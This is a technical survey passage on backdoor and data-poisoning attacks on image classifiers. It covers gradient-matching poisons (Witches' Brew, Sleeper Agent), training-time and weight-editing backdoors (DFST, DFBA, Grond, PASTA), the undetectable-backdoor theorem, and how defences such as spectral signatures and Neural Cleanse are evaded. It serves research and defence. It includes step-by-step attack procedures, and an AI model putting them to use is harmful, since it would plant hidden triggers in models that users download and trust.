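Schwarzschild and colleagues compared several poisoning attacks under common conditions, and the hidden-trigger attack did badly. They first closely recreated the original CIFAR-10 experiment, but with all ten classes. They used 800 poisons, a budget of 16, an 8 by 8 patch and a small AlexNet known to the attacker. In each of 100 trials, they drew the classes at random, retrained the last layer and checked whether one patched test image was classified as the target class. The attack succeeded in 69% of trials. They then varied the set-up to see which conditions the attack depended on.

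| Change to the set-up | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| Budget of 8 | 59 |
| 5 by 5 patch | 33 |
| ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-100 | 25 |
| 3 by 3 patch | 20 |
| ResNet-18 in place of AlexNet | 18 |
| Random crops and flips during pre-training | 11 |
| Poisons made on AlexNet, victim uses ResNet-18 | 2 |

These figures have standard errors of about three to five points. The budget result is less certain than the rest, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the original set-up already used a budget of 8. Random crops and flips are a more serious problem for an attacker, since developers routinely train with them. A network trained this way learns to produce similar features for slightly altered versions of an image, which probably makes those features harder to shift with small pixel changes.

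The benchmark combines several of these changes. The attacker may use a budget of 8 and a 5 by 5 patch. The victim takes a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-100 with crops and flips, then retrains its last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 are poisons. The success rate was 10.0% when the attacker knew the network and 9.5% when the victim used a different one. On Tiny ImageNet, the rates were 3.0% and 0.5%.

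The two CIFAR-10 figures are nearly equal, even though knowing the network should have helped the attacker. This suggests that the poisons contributed little. Success rates against the known network also did not rise steadily with more poisons, at 7% with 50 poisons, 2% with 100 and 10% with 250. Some of the successes may be ordinary classification mistakes, perhaps made more likely by the patch. Testing patched images on an unpoisoned model would settle this, but the benchmark includes no such control.

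The choice of classes does not explain why Saha and colleagues found much higher success rates, since both teams drew pairs at random. In the original experiments, accuracy on patched images was about the same for hand-picked ImageNet pairs (42.8%) as for random ones (43.7%), although Souri and colleagues write that the attack works only on hand-selected pairs. The share of poisons does not explain the difference either, since the 25 poisons in the benchmark are 10% of the target class, close to the 11% in the main ImageNet experiment. The small number of poisons cannot be the whole explanation, because 25 poisons among 2,500 images still gave a 43% success rate under conditions close to the original ones.

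The difference comes mainly from the network, its pretraining and the trigger. Saha and colleagues attacked AlexNet features, and in their main experiments the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which also supplied the victim's images. Their two-class tests also counted any mistake on a patched source image as a success. The benchmark used a ResNet pretrained with crops and flips on classes outside the victim's task, and its smaller patch changed the source images less. The original results therefore show what an attacker can do with a well-chosen patch against a known and susceptible network, while the benchmark better indicates how the attack would work against a victim who follows common training practice.

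Both teams' higher figures also depend on frozen layers. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks from scratch with 500 poisons, the success rate averaged 2.7%. Souri and colleagues used the same number of poisons and allowed the original budget of 16, but the success rate still averaged only 4.1% across three kinds of network. A network that starts from random weights has no fixed feature space for the attacker to match in advance.

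## Hiding the trigger from the training data by matching gradients

To implant a hidden trigger in a network trained from scratch, the attacker has to predict how the altered images will affect the entire training run.

### The two-level problem

The attacker chooses small changes δ to the pixels of some training images. The victim's training turns all the images into weights θ, and those weights decide whether the trigger works. Souri and colleagues write this as one minimisation inside another:

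min over δ: average of L(F(T(x); θ(δ)), t)

where θ(δ) = argmin over θ: Σ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The first line is the attacker's problem, where F is the network, T(x) is a source-class image with the trigger, and t is the target class. The average in this line is the adversarial loss, which is small when the network assigns triggered images to the target class. The second line is the victim's ordinary training on correctly labelled images. Most of the changes δᵢ are zero, and none may exceed the perturbation budget.

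To solve the first line by gradient descent, the attacker needs to know how a slight change to one pixel would alter the adversarial loss at the end of training. That pixel affects the first training step, which changes the weights for the second step, and so on. A full training run in the *MetaPoison* experiments (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) took about 100,000 steps. Differentiating through all of them directly requires storing the intermediate results of every calculation, which takes terabytes even for a classifier of handwritten digits, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). The resulting gradient would also hold for only one set of random starting weights and one order of training images, and the attacker does not know which ones the victim will use.

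### Looking two training steps ahead

Huang and colleagues approximate the problem by looking only two training steps ahead. Their attack, MetaPoison, makes a network misclassify one chosen test image and uses no trigger. Starting from weights θ₀, it computes

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(θ₀) and θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(θ₁)

and then changes the poisons' pixels in the direction that lowers the adversarial loss at θ₂. Here α is the step size and L_train is the ordinary training loss. Poisons made on a single surrogate did not work on networks with other starting weights, so the attack averages over 24 surrogates at different stages of training. It updates the pixels 60 times.

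Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, estimated the cost in epochs, or complete passes through the training data. Each look-ahead step in MetaPoison goes through the whole dataset in batches, so it costs about as much as an epoch. For every pixel update, each surrogate takes two look-ahead steps and one ordinary training step, and differentiating through them doubles the work:

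(2 + 1) × 2 × 60 × 24 = 8,640 epochs

Training the surrogates to their starting stages adds 253 epochs, for a total of 8,893. The first figure should be 276, the sum of the numbers from 0 to 23, but this hardly affects the total. Geiping and colleagues train a CIFAR-10 network for 40 epochs, so the attack takes about as much computation as 220 complete training runs.

Huang and colleagues give a much lower count of 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, but this excludes the ordinary training steps and the initial training. They used about six hours of GPU time to make 500 poisons on a small six-layer network. MetaPoison is therefore practical on CIFAR-10, but Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet this way would take more than 500 days on one GPU.

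Differentiating through a complete training run has since become feasible. Engstrom and colleagues store only a few intermediate states and recompute the others when needed. For a run of 100,000 steps, split recursively into tenths, they calculate that one gradient requires about 50 stored states and as much computation as six training runs. But with standard training, the gradients were often infinite or useless, so they had to modify the training procedure to make it respond more smoothly to changes in the data, which an attacker who only supplies images cannot do. They used the method to reduce a CIFAR-10 model's overall accuracy from 92% to 78%, not to implant a backdoor.

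### Imitating a mislabelled image

Geiping and colleagues alter training images without simulating later training steps. An attacker who could mislabel images would add the chosen test image to the training set with the wrong label, as BadNets does with triggered images. Training would then move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on this mislabelled image. An attacker who has to keep the labels correct can instead alter other images until training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction.

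Let g_adv be the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights, and g_poison the gradient of the ordinary loss on the poisons with their correct labels. If the two were equal throughout training, every step that fitted the poisons would also fit the missing mislabelled image. Exact equality is out of reach because the size of gradients varies greatly during training, so Geiping and colleagues match only their directions. They take a network trained on clean data, hold its weights fixed and minimise

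B = 1 − (g_adv · g_poison) / (‖g_adv‖ ‖g_poison‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The attacker can reduce B because the gradient an image produces depends on its pixels.

Suppose the network has only two weights and g_adv is (3, 4). A clean target-class image might produce the gradient (1, −2). Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a step size of 0.1 changes them by (−0.1, +0.2). The adversarial loss then changes by about 3 × (−0.1) + 4 × 0.2 = +0.5, which makes the attack less likely to succeed. If the attacker alters the pixels until the image produces the gradient (2, 1), B falls from 1.45 to 0.11, and the same step size changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1) and the adversarial loss by about −1.0.

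Feature matching matches gradients only in the last layer. If two images have the same features and the same label, they produce the same gradient there. Gradient matching includes the weights of every layer, so it doesn't require the earlier layers to stay frozen.

### When the adversarial loss falls

The example treats the adversarial loss as a flat slope, but in reality the slope changes as the weights move. Let C be a limit on how fast it can change. If g is the gradient the victim follows and α the step size, then after one step

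new L_adv ≤ old L_adv − α (g_adv · g) + α² C ‖g‖²

The adversarial loss is therefore certain to fall if

αC < cos γ · ‖g_adv‖ / ‖g‖

where γ is the angle between the gradients. (The main text of *Witches' Brew* prints the ratio upside down, but the proof has it this way round.) In the example, cos γ is 0.894 and the ratio of the lengths is 2.24, so the right-hand side is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the loss falls whenever C is below 20.

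Geiping and colleagues prove that if this condition holds with some margin, and the cosine eventually stays above a fixed positive number, then g_adv shrinks towards zero. The victim's training therefore ends where the adversarial loss is flat, but the loss there is not necessarily low, so the proof does not guarantee a successful attack.

The attacker also cannot ensure that the assumptions hold. In the proof, g is the gradient over the whole training set, which is mostly clean images, and the angle has to stay favourable at all the weights the victim's model passes through during training. The attacker aligns only the poisons' gradient, and only at one set of weights. Geiping and colleagues measured the average cosine during real training runs. It stayed positive throughout for a poisoned ResNet-18, but turned negative after the first phase for a clean one.

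### Results for single images

Each update of the pixels requires only the poisons and one trained network, so the attack needs far less computation than MetaPoison. Poisoning ImageNet took less than four hours of GPU time. Geiping and colleagues make 250 updates from each of eight random starting points and keep the best set of poisons. During the updates, they also crop and flip the poisons at random, as the victim is likely to do. On CIFAR-10, this raised the success rate from 32.5% to 91.3% against a victim who altered the training images. Against a victim who did not alter them, the attack succeeded 100% of the time without this step.

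They also tested other objectives with the rest of the method unchanged. On a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a budget of 16, gradient matching succeeded 90.0% of the time, while the Poison Frogs objective, which matches features, succeeded 1.3% of the time. The original MetaPoison program reached 42.5%. On a six-layer network with a budget of 32, the Poison Frogs objective rose to 52.5%, compared with 86.3% for gradient matching, so feature matching can sometimes work when a shallow network is trained from scratch.

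These poisons target one known image, and the method quickly becomes less effective as targets are added. At a fixed poisoning rate of 1%, the success rate fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. For 16 targets, it was 18% even with four times as many poisons. Geiping and colleagues chose the targets at random, so the targets' gradients had little in common. A backdoor's target images all belong to one class and carry the same trigger, which probably gives their gradients a shared direction.

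### How Sleeper Agent makes a reusable trigger

Sleeper Agent, which Souri and colleagues built on this method in 2021, replaces the single test image with many source-class training images. It pastes the trigger onto them at random positions and averages the gradients they would produce with the target label. The attacker uses these patched images only to compute g_adv and never publishes them. The poisons are target-class images with small pixel changes and correct labels.

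Sleeper Agent also poisons only the target-class images with the largest gradients, because images that the network already classifies with confidence hardly change its weights.

The other addition corrects a mismatch between surrogate and victim. Poisons made on a network trained only on clean data may suit that network too closely, while the victim trains on the poisons from the beginning. Souri and colleagues therefore retrain the surrogate on the unfinished poisons several times while they are making them. The full procedure on CIFAR-10 is:

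1. Train a surrogate on the clean training set.
2. Select the 500 target-class images with the largest gradients, and add a random change within the perturbation budget to each.
3. Compute g_adv from patched source-class images and g_poison from the current poisons.
4. Adjust the poisons' pixels to bring the two gradients closer in direction, and keep the changes within the budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 250 updates, and retrain the surrogate on the partly poisoned training set after updates 50, 100, 150 and 200.

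Training the surrogate five times for 40 epochs each takes 200 epochs. That is much more than *Witches' Brew* needs, but a small fraction of the estimate for MetaPoison.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The trigger in the main experiments was a colourful 8 by 8 patch, shown only at test time. The victim used the same kind of network as the attacker but trained it from new random weights. With 500 poisons (1% of the training set, or 10% of the target class) and a budget of 16, the attack success rate was 85.3% on ResNet-18, 75.2% on VGG11 (an older convolutional network) and 72.9% on MobileNetV2 (a compact one for phones). The feature-matching attack by Saha and colleagues had an average success rate of about 4% under the same limits. Clean accuracy on ResNet-18 was 92.2%, compared with 92.3% without poisoning.

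The success rate depends heavily on both the number of poisons and the budget. The table gives the results for ResNet-18.

| Poisons, budget of 16 | Attack success rate (%) | Budget, 500 poisons | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.7 | 8 | 37.3 |
| 100 | 49.8 | 10 | 55.8 |
| 250 | 72.5 | 12 | 63.3 |
| 400 | 81.4 | 14 | 78.0 |
| 500 | 85.3 | 16 | 85.3 |

The result for a budget of 8 matters most if someone inspects the training images closely.

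Results also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Souri and colleagues report that most trials with four rounds of retraining exceeded 95%, so a minority must have done far worse. In a separate test with a new random patch in each of 24 runs, the average was 82.1%, and its standard error implies a standard deviation of about 28 points. The choice of classes explains part of this variation, since some classes contain large objects that dominate the picture even with the patch on it.

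Souri and colleagues removed parts of the method to measure their effect. Without retraining the surrogate or selecting the images, the success rate was 19.3% when the patch was always in the bottom right corner and 34.0% when its position was random. With random positions, retraining alone raised the rate to 59.4%, selection alone to 63.5%, and both together to 85.3%. Doubling the retraining rounds from four to eight added only about one point. The average cosine similarity between the gradients during the victim's training was also much higher with both retraining and selection, which fits the explanation that alignment makes the attack work.

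The poisons do not have to belong to the target class. When Souri and colleagues selected the images with the largest gradients from all ten classes, the attack succeeded 41.9% of the time with 1% of the training set poisoned and 66.5% of the time with 3% poisoned. A feature-matching attack could not use such a mix because it needs the poisons to have the target label.

### Unfamiliar networks and ImageNet

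Poisons made on a single ResNet-18 succeeded only 29.1% of the time when the victim trained a MobileNetV2 and 32.0% when the victim trained a VGG11. Making the poisons on several kinds of network at once helped considerably. Souri and colleagues used four surrogates of two kinds, without retraining, for the results in the middle column below, and six surrogates, including the victim's type, for those in the last column.

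| Victim | Victim's type not among the surrogates (%) | Victim's type included (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.1 | 68.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 42.4 | 67.3 |
| VGG11 | 55.3 | 85.4 |

On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 44.0% of the time on ResNet-18 and 41.0% on MobileNetV2, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Souri and colleagues poisoned 500 images, which they report as 0.05% of the training set. But an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images, so they poisoned at least 38% of the target class. The success rate was 27.3% with 250 poisons, and 28.0% with 500 poisons and a perturbation budget of 8. Leaving out the retraining reduced the 44.0% rate to 22.0%.

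Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 67.8% for the poisoned ResNet-18 and 69.8% for the unpoisoned one, a larger gap than on CIFAR-10. The 69.8% figure appears to come from a downloaded network, so a different training schedule may explain part of the gap.

### Tests against defences

Souri and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 attack against defences available in 2021. Activation clustering, like spectral signatures, removes suspicious training images. It finds them by grouping images by their internal representations. Other defences change how the network is trained. Differentially private training limits each image's influence and adds noise to the gradients, mixup trains on blends of two images, and adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network. Neuron pruning removes suspicious neurons from the trained network. STRIP blends other images into each test image and rejects the test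 image if its predicted class hardly changes.

| Defence | Attack success rate (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 92.3 |
| Mixup | 69.8 | 91.3 |
| STRIP | 62.7 | 92.2 |
| Adversarial training | 52.8 | 88.6 |
| Spectral signatures | 37.2 | 89.9 |
| Neuron pruning, threshold 0.10 | 27.9 | 71.8 |
| Activation clustering | 15.2 | 72.4 |
| Differentially private training | 13.1 | 70.0 |

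Souri and colleagues conclude that the defences either leave the attack working or reduce accuracy too much to be practical. This is true of most of them, but spectral signatures more than halved the attack's success rate while lowering accuracy by 2.4 points. A developer might accept that loss, although an attack that works on a third of images is still harmful. Neural Cleanse did not flag the backdoored class in any trial.

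### Later tests

In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) reran Sleeper Agent with a longer training schedule of 160 epochs. The success rate on ResNet-18 was 90.9%, slightly higher than the original result, even though longer training might have let the network unlearn the backdoor. With a budget of 8, the success rate was 31.5%, slightly lower than the original result at that budget. The success rate of the single-image attack from *Witches' Brew* fell to 72.9%, which He and colleagues attribute to the longer training.

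They also propose an improvement. Before matching gradients, they move the surrogate's weights a short distance ρ in the direction that most increases the adversarial loss:

v = ρ · g_adv / ‖g_adv‖

They then compute g_adv at θ + v and match the poisons' gradient to it. The poisons therefore have to work for a nearby network on which the attack does worse, which should make them less sensitive to differences between the surrogate and the victim. The next table gives attack success rates for poisons made on ResNet-18, with 1% of the training set poisoned.

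| Victim and dataset | Budget | Sleeper Agent (%) | With the extra step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 90.9 | 98.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 31.5 | 49.3 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 94.1 | 98.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 16 | 58.3 | 72.4 |
| Pretrained vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 24.7 | 26.3 |

The CIFAR-100 attack is less practical than the 1% rate suggests, because 500 images are the entire target class.

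Some of the other figures are less reliable. He et al. report Sleeper Agent's success rate on VGG11 as 85.8% in one comparison and 31.9% in another, and do not explain the difference. The 31.9% figure and their 69.7% for a victim who uses mixup match the numbers from 2021 almost exactly, so He et al. may have copied both instead of measuring them again.

The low result on the vision transformer has at least two possible explanations. The poisons were made on a ResNet-18 and may have transferred poorly, since Sleeper Agent had already become much less effective when transferred between convolutional networks. Transformers may also be harder to backdoor with few poisons, as Yang and colleagues found when they trained two from scratch with the checkerboard trigger. They suggest that those transformers learned the trigger less well because they also learned the ordinary task less well, but this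 explanation is less likely for a pretrained transformer. Making the poisons on a transformer surrogate would help separate the two explanations, but He and colleagues made all of theirs on ResNet-18. Tajalli and colleagues included a transformer in their 2026 comparison of ten attacks but did not test Sleeper Agent.

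## Backdoors placed through the training process or the weights

An attacker who trains the network before delivering it can measure how it responds internally to the trigger and adjust the loss or the weights until that response looks ordinary. The attacker also does not have to guess how the victim will train.

The victim of such a supply-chain attack usually has only the weights and some clean images. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses these to look for a backdoor's target class. For each class, the method computes the shortest single shift in feature space that would move every available clean image into that class. Backdoor training tends to pull the target class's boundary towards the other classes, so the target class should need an unusually short shift. Iwahana and colleagues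 tested 18 backdoored models, covering six attacks and three datasets, and the target class had the shortest shift in all of them. However, the threshold for "unusually short" differed between datasets, so a victim with one suspect model might not know where to set it. The paper does not test any of the attacks described below.

### A training loss that hides the trigger's internal effect

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, start from an ordinary backdoor, a white 4 by 4 square on 5% of the training images with the target label. They then add a second network, the discriminator D, which tries to tell from an image's position in feature space, H(x), whether the image carries the trigger. The classifier trains to minimise

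L(f(x), y) − λ · L_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

The first term is the usual classification loss, in which y is the target label if x carries the trigger. B(x) is 1 for triggered images and 0 for clean ones, and L_D is the discriminator's own loss. The discriminator trains to lower L_D, while the minus sign makes the classifier train to raise it. If half the images carry the trigger, L_D is near 0 when the discriminator separates the two groups perfectly and about 0.69 when it does no better than chance. With λ = 10, the classifier's total loss is therefore 6.9 lower when the groups are indistinguishable than when they are perfectly separated, so training strongly favours weights that make the groups indistinguishable. The last layer receives only H(x) and still has to assign triggered images to the target class, so H(x) for those images has to end up close to its values for clean images of that class.

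On CIFAR-10, filtering the training data with spectral signatures and retraining cut the ordinary backdoor's success rate to 1.5%, but the backdoor trained with the added loss still succeeded 97.3% of the time. With activation clustering, the rates were 1.9% and 96.2%. Neuron pruning removed the ordinary backdoor with almost no drop in clean accuracy. It removed the backdoor trained with the added loss only by reducing clean accuracy to about 20% (guessing gives 10%).

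The two filtering results assume an unusual victim, who has the poisoned training set but inspects it with the attacker's network. That victim could instead train a new network on the data without the added loss, which would produce the ordinary backdoor that the filters nearly eliminated. The pruning result matters more to a victim who has only the model. That victim could still try Neural Cleanse, because the added loss leaves the trigger a small white square.

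Tan and Shokri also describe a version that targets a pruning defence, which removes neurons starting with those whose average activation differs most between clean and triggered images. The attacker first runs this defence to find the backdoor neurons, then retrains the model to shrink their activations by a factor of up to a million. A difference of 5 can become 0.000005, so the defence prunes other neurons first. But the weights that carry these small activations to the output probably have to grow to compensate, and a victim could look for large weights.

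### An image style as the trigger

A network trained on poisoned images may learn a simpler trigger than the attacker intended. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a trigger that made photographs look as if they were taken at sunset. The network learned to react to a purplish tint, so a plain colour filter also activated the backdoor. Such simple features tend to depend on a few strongly responding neurons, which defences can find.

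The DFST attack creates the sunset style with a CycleGAN, which trains two generators to translate between two sets of pictures without matched examples. One generator turns ordinary images into sunset images and the other turns them back. Training requires a picture translated to the other style and back to closely match the original, which preserves its content. Cheng and colleagues used 250 sunset photographs and a tenth of the training images from each class. The attacker keeps the first generator secret and uses it to add the trigger.

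To stop the network from relying on simple features, the attack alternates between poisoning and what Cheng and colleagues call detoxification:

1. Train the classifier on clean images and on sunset versions with the target label, until both clean accuracy and attack success are high.
2. Find the neurons whose activations differ most between clean images and their sunset versions.
3. Train another generator to alter clean images so that they strongly activate only these neurons. In the example, this would give the images a purplish tint.
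4. Add the altered images to the training set with their correct labels, and retrain.
5. Repeat until step 3 no longer produces such images or the computing budget runs out.

WaNet's disturbed warps serve the same purpose, since they also show the network correctly labeled near misses. But WaNet's attacker chooses the near misses in advance, while DFST derives them from what the network has learned. Each round of DFST makes the backdoor depend on more neurons, each of which reacts less. More rounds therefore make the backdoor harder to find but take longer.

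The attacker needs the model, the training data and control of the training process. A victim can inspect the weights and run clean images through the network, but does not have the generator. The sunset style changes different pixels in different images, and Cheng and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse and two other scanners failed to detect the backdoors in their models. They call a trigger stealthy if the altered image still looks like a natural picture of its true class. This is a weaker requirement than invisibility, and anyone comparing the image with the original would probably notice the change.

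### Editing the weights without any data

*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes DFBA, an attack that requires no training. It changes a few of a trained model's weights by hand to create a path through the network that uses one channel in each layer (a channel is the set of outputs from one filter).

The path starts with a first-layer filter that acts as a switch. To get the strongest possible response from this filter, the attacker sets each pixel of a small patch to its maximum where the filter's weight is positive and to its minimum where the weight is negative. The attacker then lowers the filter's bias, a constant added to its output, until almost nothing except this patch produces a positive value. The network's activation function turns negative values into 0, so the filter stays off for almost all other inputs.

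Suppose the patch has only two pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and the filter's weights are +1 and −1. The trigger is then (1, 0), which gives a response of 1. With a bias of −0.9, the switch outputs 0.1. Clean pixels of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which the activation function turns into 0. In each later layer, the attacker disconnects the chosen channel from all others except the previous one on the path, and amplifies the signal. If three layers each multiply it by 10, the switch's 0.1 becomes 100. The last layer adds this to the target class's score and subtracts it from the other classes' scores. On a clean image, the path carries 0, so it doesn't change the scores.

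An attacker using DFBA must be able to read and change the weights but needs no training images. The victim has no poisoned data to inspect, but can look for channels that take their input from a single earlier channel and greatly amplify it. Tajalli and colleagues found that this concentration makes DFBA conspicuous under some measures of the weights. A victim who can get the original model from its developer could also compare the two files.

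### Few traces in the weights, with correct labels

Grond, from the 2025 paper on parameter space by Xu, Liu and colleagues, aims to avoid concentrating the backdoor in a few channels. Its trigger is a faint pattern that already pushes images towards the target class, much like the trigger in Narcissus, and it is added only to images of that class. During training, an extra step repeatedly finds channels whose weights could amplify a small change in their input unusually strongly, and weakens those channels. This forces the backdoor to spread over many channels.

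Grond's poisoned images keep their correct labels, but the attacker must still control the training process. Someone who only supplied the images could not carry out the extra training step, so the attack would be ordinary clean-label poisoning. The correct labels do not help the attacker deceive a customer who receives only the finished model, but they matter if the attacker must also show the training set to someone, such as an auditor.

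Tajalli and colleagues tested DFST, DFBA and Grond on ResNet-18. Each cell in the table below gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, both in per cent. DFST poisoned 5% of the training set, and Grond poisoned between 0.4% and 5%.

| Dataset | No backdoor | DFST | DFBA | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 95.0 / 100 | 94.3 / 100 | 94.7 / 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3 | 73.6 / 100 | 72.0 / 100 | 74.7 / 58.7 |
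| Tiny ImageNet | 59.2 | 59.2 / 100 | 56.0 / 100 | 59.0 / 76.3 |
| Imagenette | 87.7 | 88.7 / 99.5 | 87.6 / 100 | 87.0 / 60.2 |

DFBA always succeeds, but it lowers clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by three points, perhaps because the channels on its path no longer help classify ordinary images. Grond's success rate is much lower on three of the four datasets, even though it poisons a large share of the target class (about half on CIFAR-10). With 0.3% of Imagenette poisoned, Grond succeeded only 1.8% of the time, while DFST succeeded 99.7% of the time. These figures do not show how much of Grond's lower success rate is due to its correct labels and how much to its weakened channels.

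### What changes with vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector. Its attention layers compare every square with every other, so information from one square can affect all the others at once, whereas a filter in a convolutional network covers only a small neighbourhood.

*PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind LADDER, tested how well a trigger works when it appears in a different place from where it was during training. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a patch worked only in almost exactly its training position. Its success rate averaged over all positions was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. In a vision transformer, which divides the image into squares, a faint trigger trained in the central square had an average success rate of 79.8% over all 196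 squares. The comparison somewhat favours the transformer, because the team moved its trigger by whole squares but moved the convolutional network's trigger by single pixels. Convolutional networks can also learn a trigger that works anywhere if the attacker varies its position, as Saha and colleagues did.

PASTA uses this effect to make a faint trigger work in any square. During training, it adds the trigger to one of nine squares, five around the centre and four in the corners. It chooses each corner less often, because a trigger trained there spreads poorly to other squares. The attack alternates between adjusting the trigger to activate the backdoor with as small a change as possible and adjusting the model to classify clean images correctly and triggered ones as the target class. Both steps also penalize differences between the attention maps of the clean and triggered images. These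 maps show how much weight the model gives to each square, and earlier attacks on transformers often produced a bright spot at the trigger.

The attacker fully controls the architecture, weights and training, and publishes the model for others to download. The victim can inspect the weights and attention maps, but measures designed for convolutional channels do not apply directly.

PASTA's success rate, averaged over all squares, was at least 97.7% on each of four datasets. An earlier attack, BadViT, also reached at least 99.8% on this measure, but its trigger was clearly visible, so PASTA's main advance is its faint trigger. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by 3.9 points, from 77.3% to 73.4%, although the paper's text gives the largest drop as 2.96.

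Liu and colleagues also altered the test images to see whether the trigger would still work. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on ten ImageNet classes, with the trigger in one square or in ten.

| Change to the test image | Trigger in one square | Trigger in ten squares |
|---|---|---|
| Black square over the area with most attention | 57.4 | 100 |
| Random squares removed | 38.2 | 92.6 |
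| Squares shuffled | 43.0 | 92.2 |
| Light blur (3 by 3 pixels) | 62.3 | 100 |
| Stronger blur (5 by 5 pixels) | 1.2 | 4.5 |

The attack therefore needs ten squares to withstand most of these changes, but Liu and colleagues measured the trigger's visibility with only one, using similarity formulas rather than human viewers. The stronger blur almost eliminated the attack even with ten squares, and it reduced clean accuracy by about one point or less. The blur was less effective on CIFAR-10, where the attack still succeeded 82.2% of the time with ten squares in fixed positions.

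### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ask whether any test could find every backdoor. They compare an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that also produces a secret key for activating the backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two procedures' models apart noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the security parameter, which sets the size of the secret key.

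The definition has two versions, which differ in the observer's access to the model. An observer with query access can submit inputs and read the outputs, while one with full access also has the model's complete description, including its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a separate result for each version.

The result for query access applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone with the public key can check. The attacker adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its answer, and otherwise it gives the original answer. The attacker activates the backdoor by hiding a valid signature in slight changes to the input. Anyone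 else who found an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ would have forged a signature, which no efficient method can do under the assumption. An observer with full access, however, could see the signature check.

The main result for full access covers a much narrower type of model, called random Fourier features. It has a first layer of random features that never changes, and training adjusts only the layer after it. For an input x, each feature is

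φ(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b))

where g is a random vector and b a random number. The attacker picks a secret vector s and draws each g so that g · s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then moves the expression inside the brackets by about one half, which reverses the sign of the cosine. If g · x + b is 0.1, for example, the feature changes from cos(0.2π) = 0.81 to cos(1.2π) = −0.81. All the features reverse together, so the score reverses too, and a model with two classes switches its answer unless the score was very close to zero.

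The attacker tampers only with the choice of the vectors g and trains the second layer honestly. To an observer who does not know s, these vectors look like ordinary random ones. Any efficient method of distinguishing the two without s would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard, even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple network with one random hidden layer, under a different assumption.

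If their assumptions hold, these results rule out an efficient test that catches every possible backdoor. They do not imply that any particular backdoor evades every test, and none of the image attacks above uses either construction. The full-access proofs cover models with random, untrained features, while training a ResNet or a vision transformer normally adjusts every layer. The query-access result does apply to such networks, but it is more relevant to a customer who can only send images to someone else's server than to a victim who downloads a model and so has its weights.

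Cao and colleagues also call DFBA "provably undetectable", but in a weaker sense. Their proofs cover only particular defences under stated conditions, so other tests, such as looking for the isolated channels, might still detect it.

A victim may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, averaging a model's answers over many copies of an input, each with random noise added, can neutralise a backdoor that relies on small changes to the input. They also construct backdoors that survive further training, so further training is a less reliable defence in theory.

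## What traces hidden backdoors leave and how well defences find them

None of the image attacks described so far has been proven to evade every efficient test, so researchers have to measure how well each one is hidden. Tajalli and colleagues made the broadest measurements, running ten attacks on four image datasets and looking for traces in the triggered image, the features and the weights. None of the ten is a hidden-trigger attack, because nine put the trigger into the training images and the tenth, DFBA, uses no training images. Evidence on how well hidden-trigger attacks avoid detection comes mainly from the attackers' own tests.

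### Measuring a trace

Tajalli and colleagues used ten measures of how much a trigger changes an image, and these can rank triggers differently. On CIFAR-100, the BadNets patch changes pixel values by an average of only 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 255, because it leaves most of the image unchanged. BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours, changes them by an average of 2.0. But the largest change to any single value is about 214 for the patch and only 5 for BppAttack.

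For the features, one measure is the silhouette score, which shows how clearly the poisoned images form a group separate from the clean ones. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its own group and b its average distance to the images in the other group. Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 2 and b = 5, the score is 0.6. With a = 4.0 and b = 4.2, it is about 0.05, so the groups almost completely overlap. On CIFAR-10, the average score was 0.51 for BadNets with 5% of the training set poisoned, and 0.05 for Adap-Patch, an attack designed to make the groups overlap, with 0.3% poisoned. These scores are only roughly comparable because they come from a two-dimensional map of the features that distorts distances.

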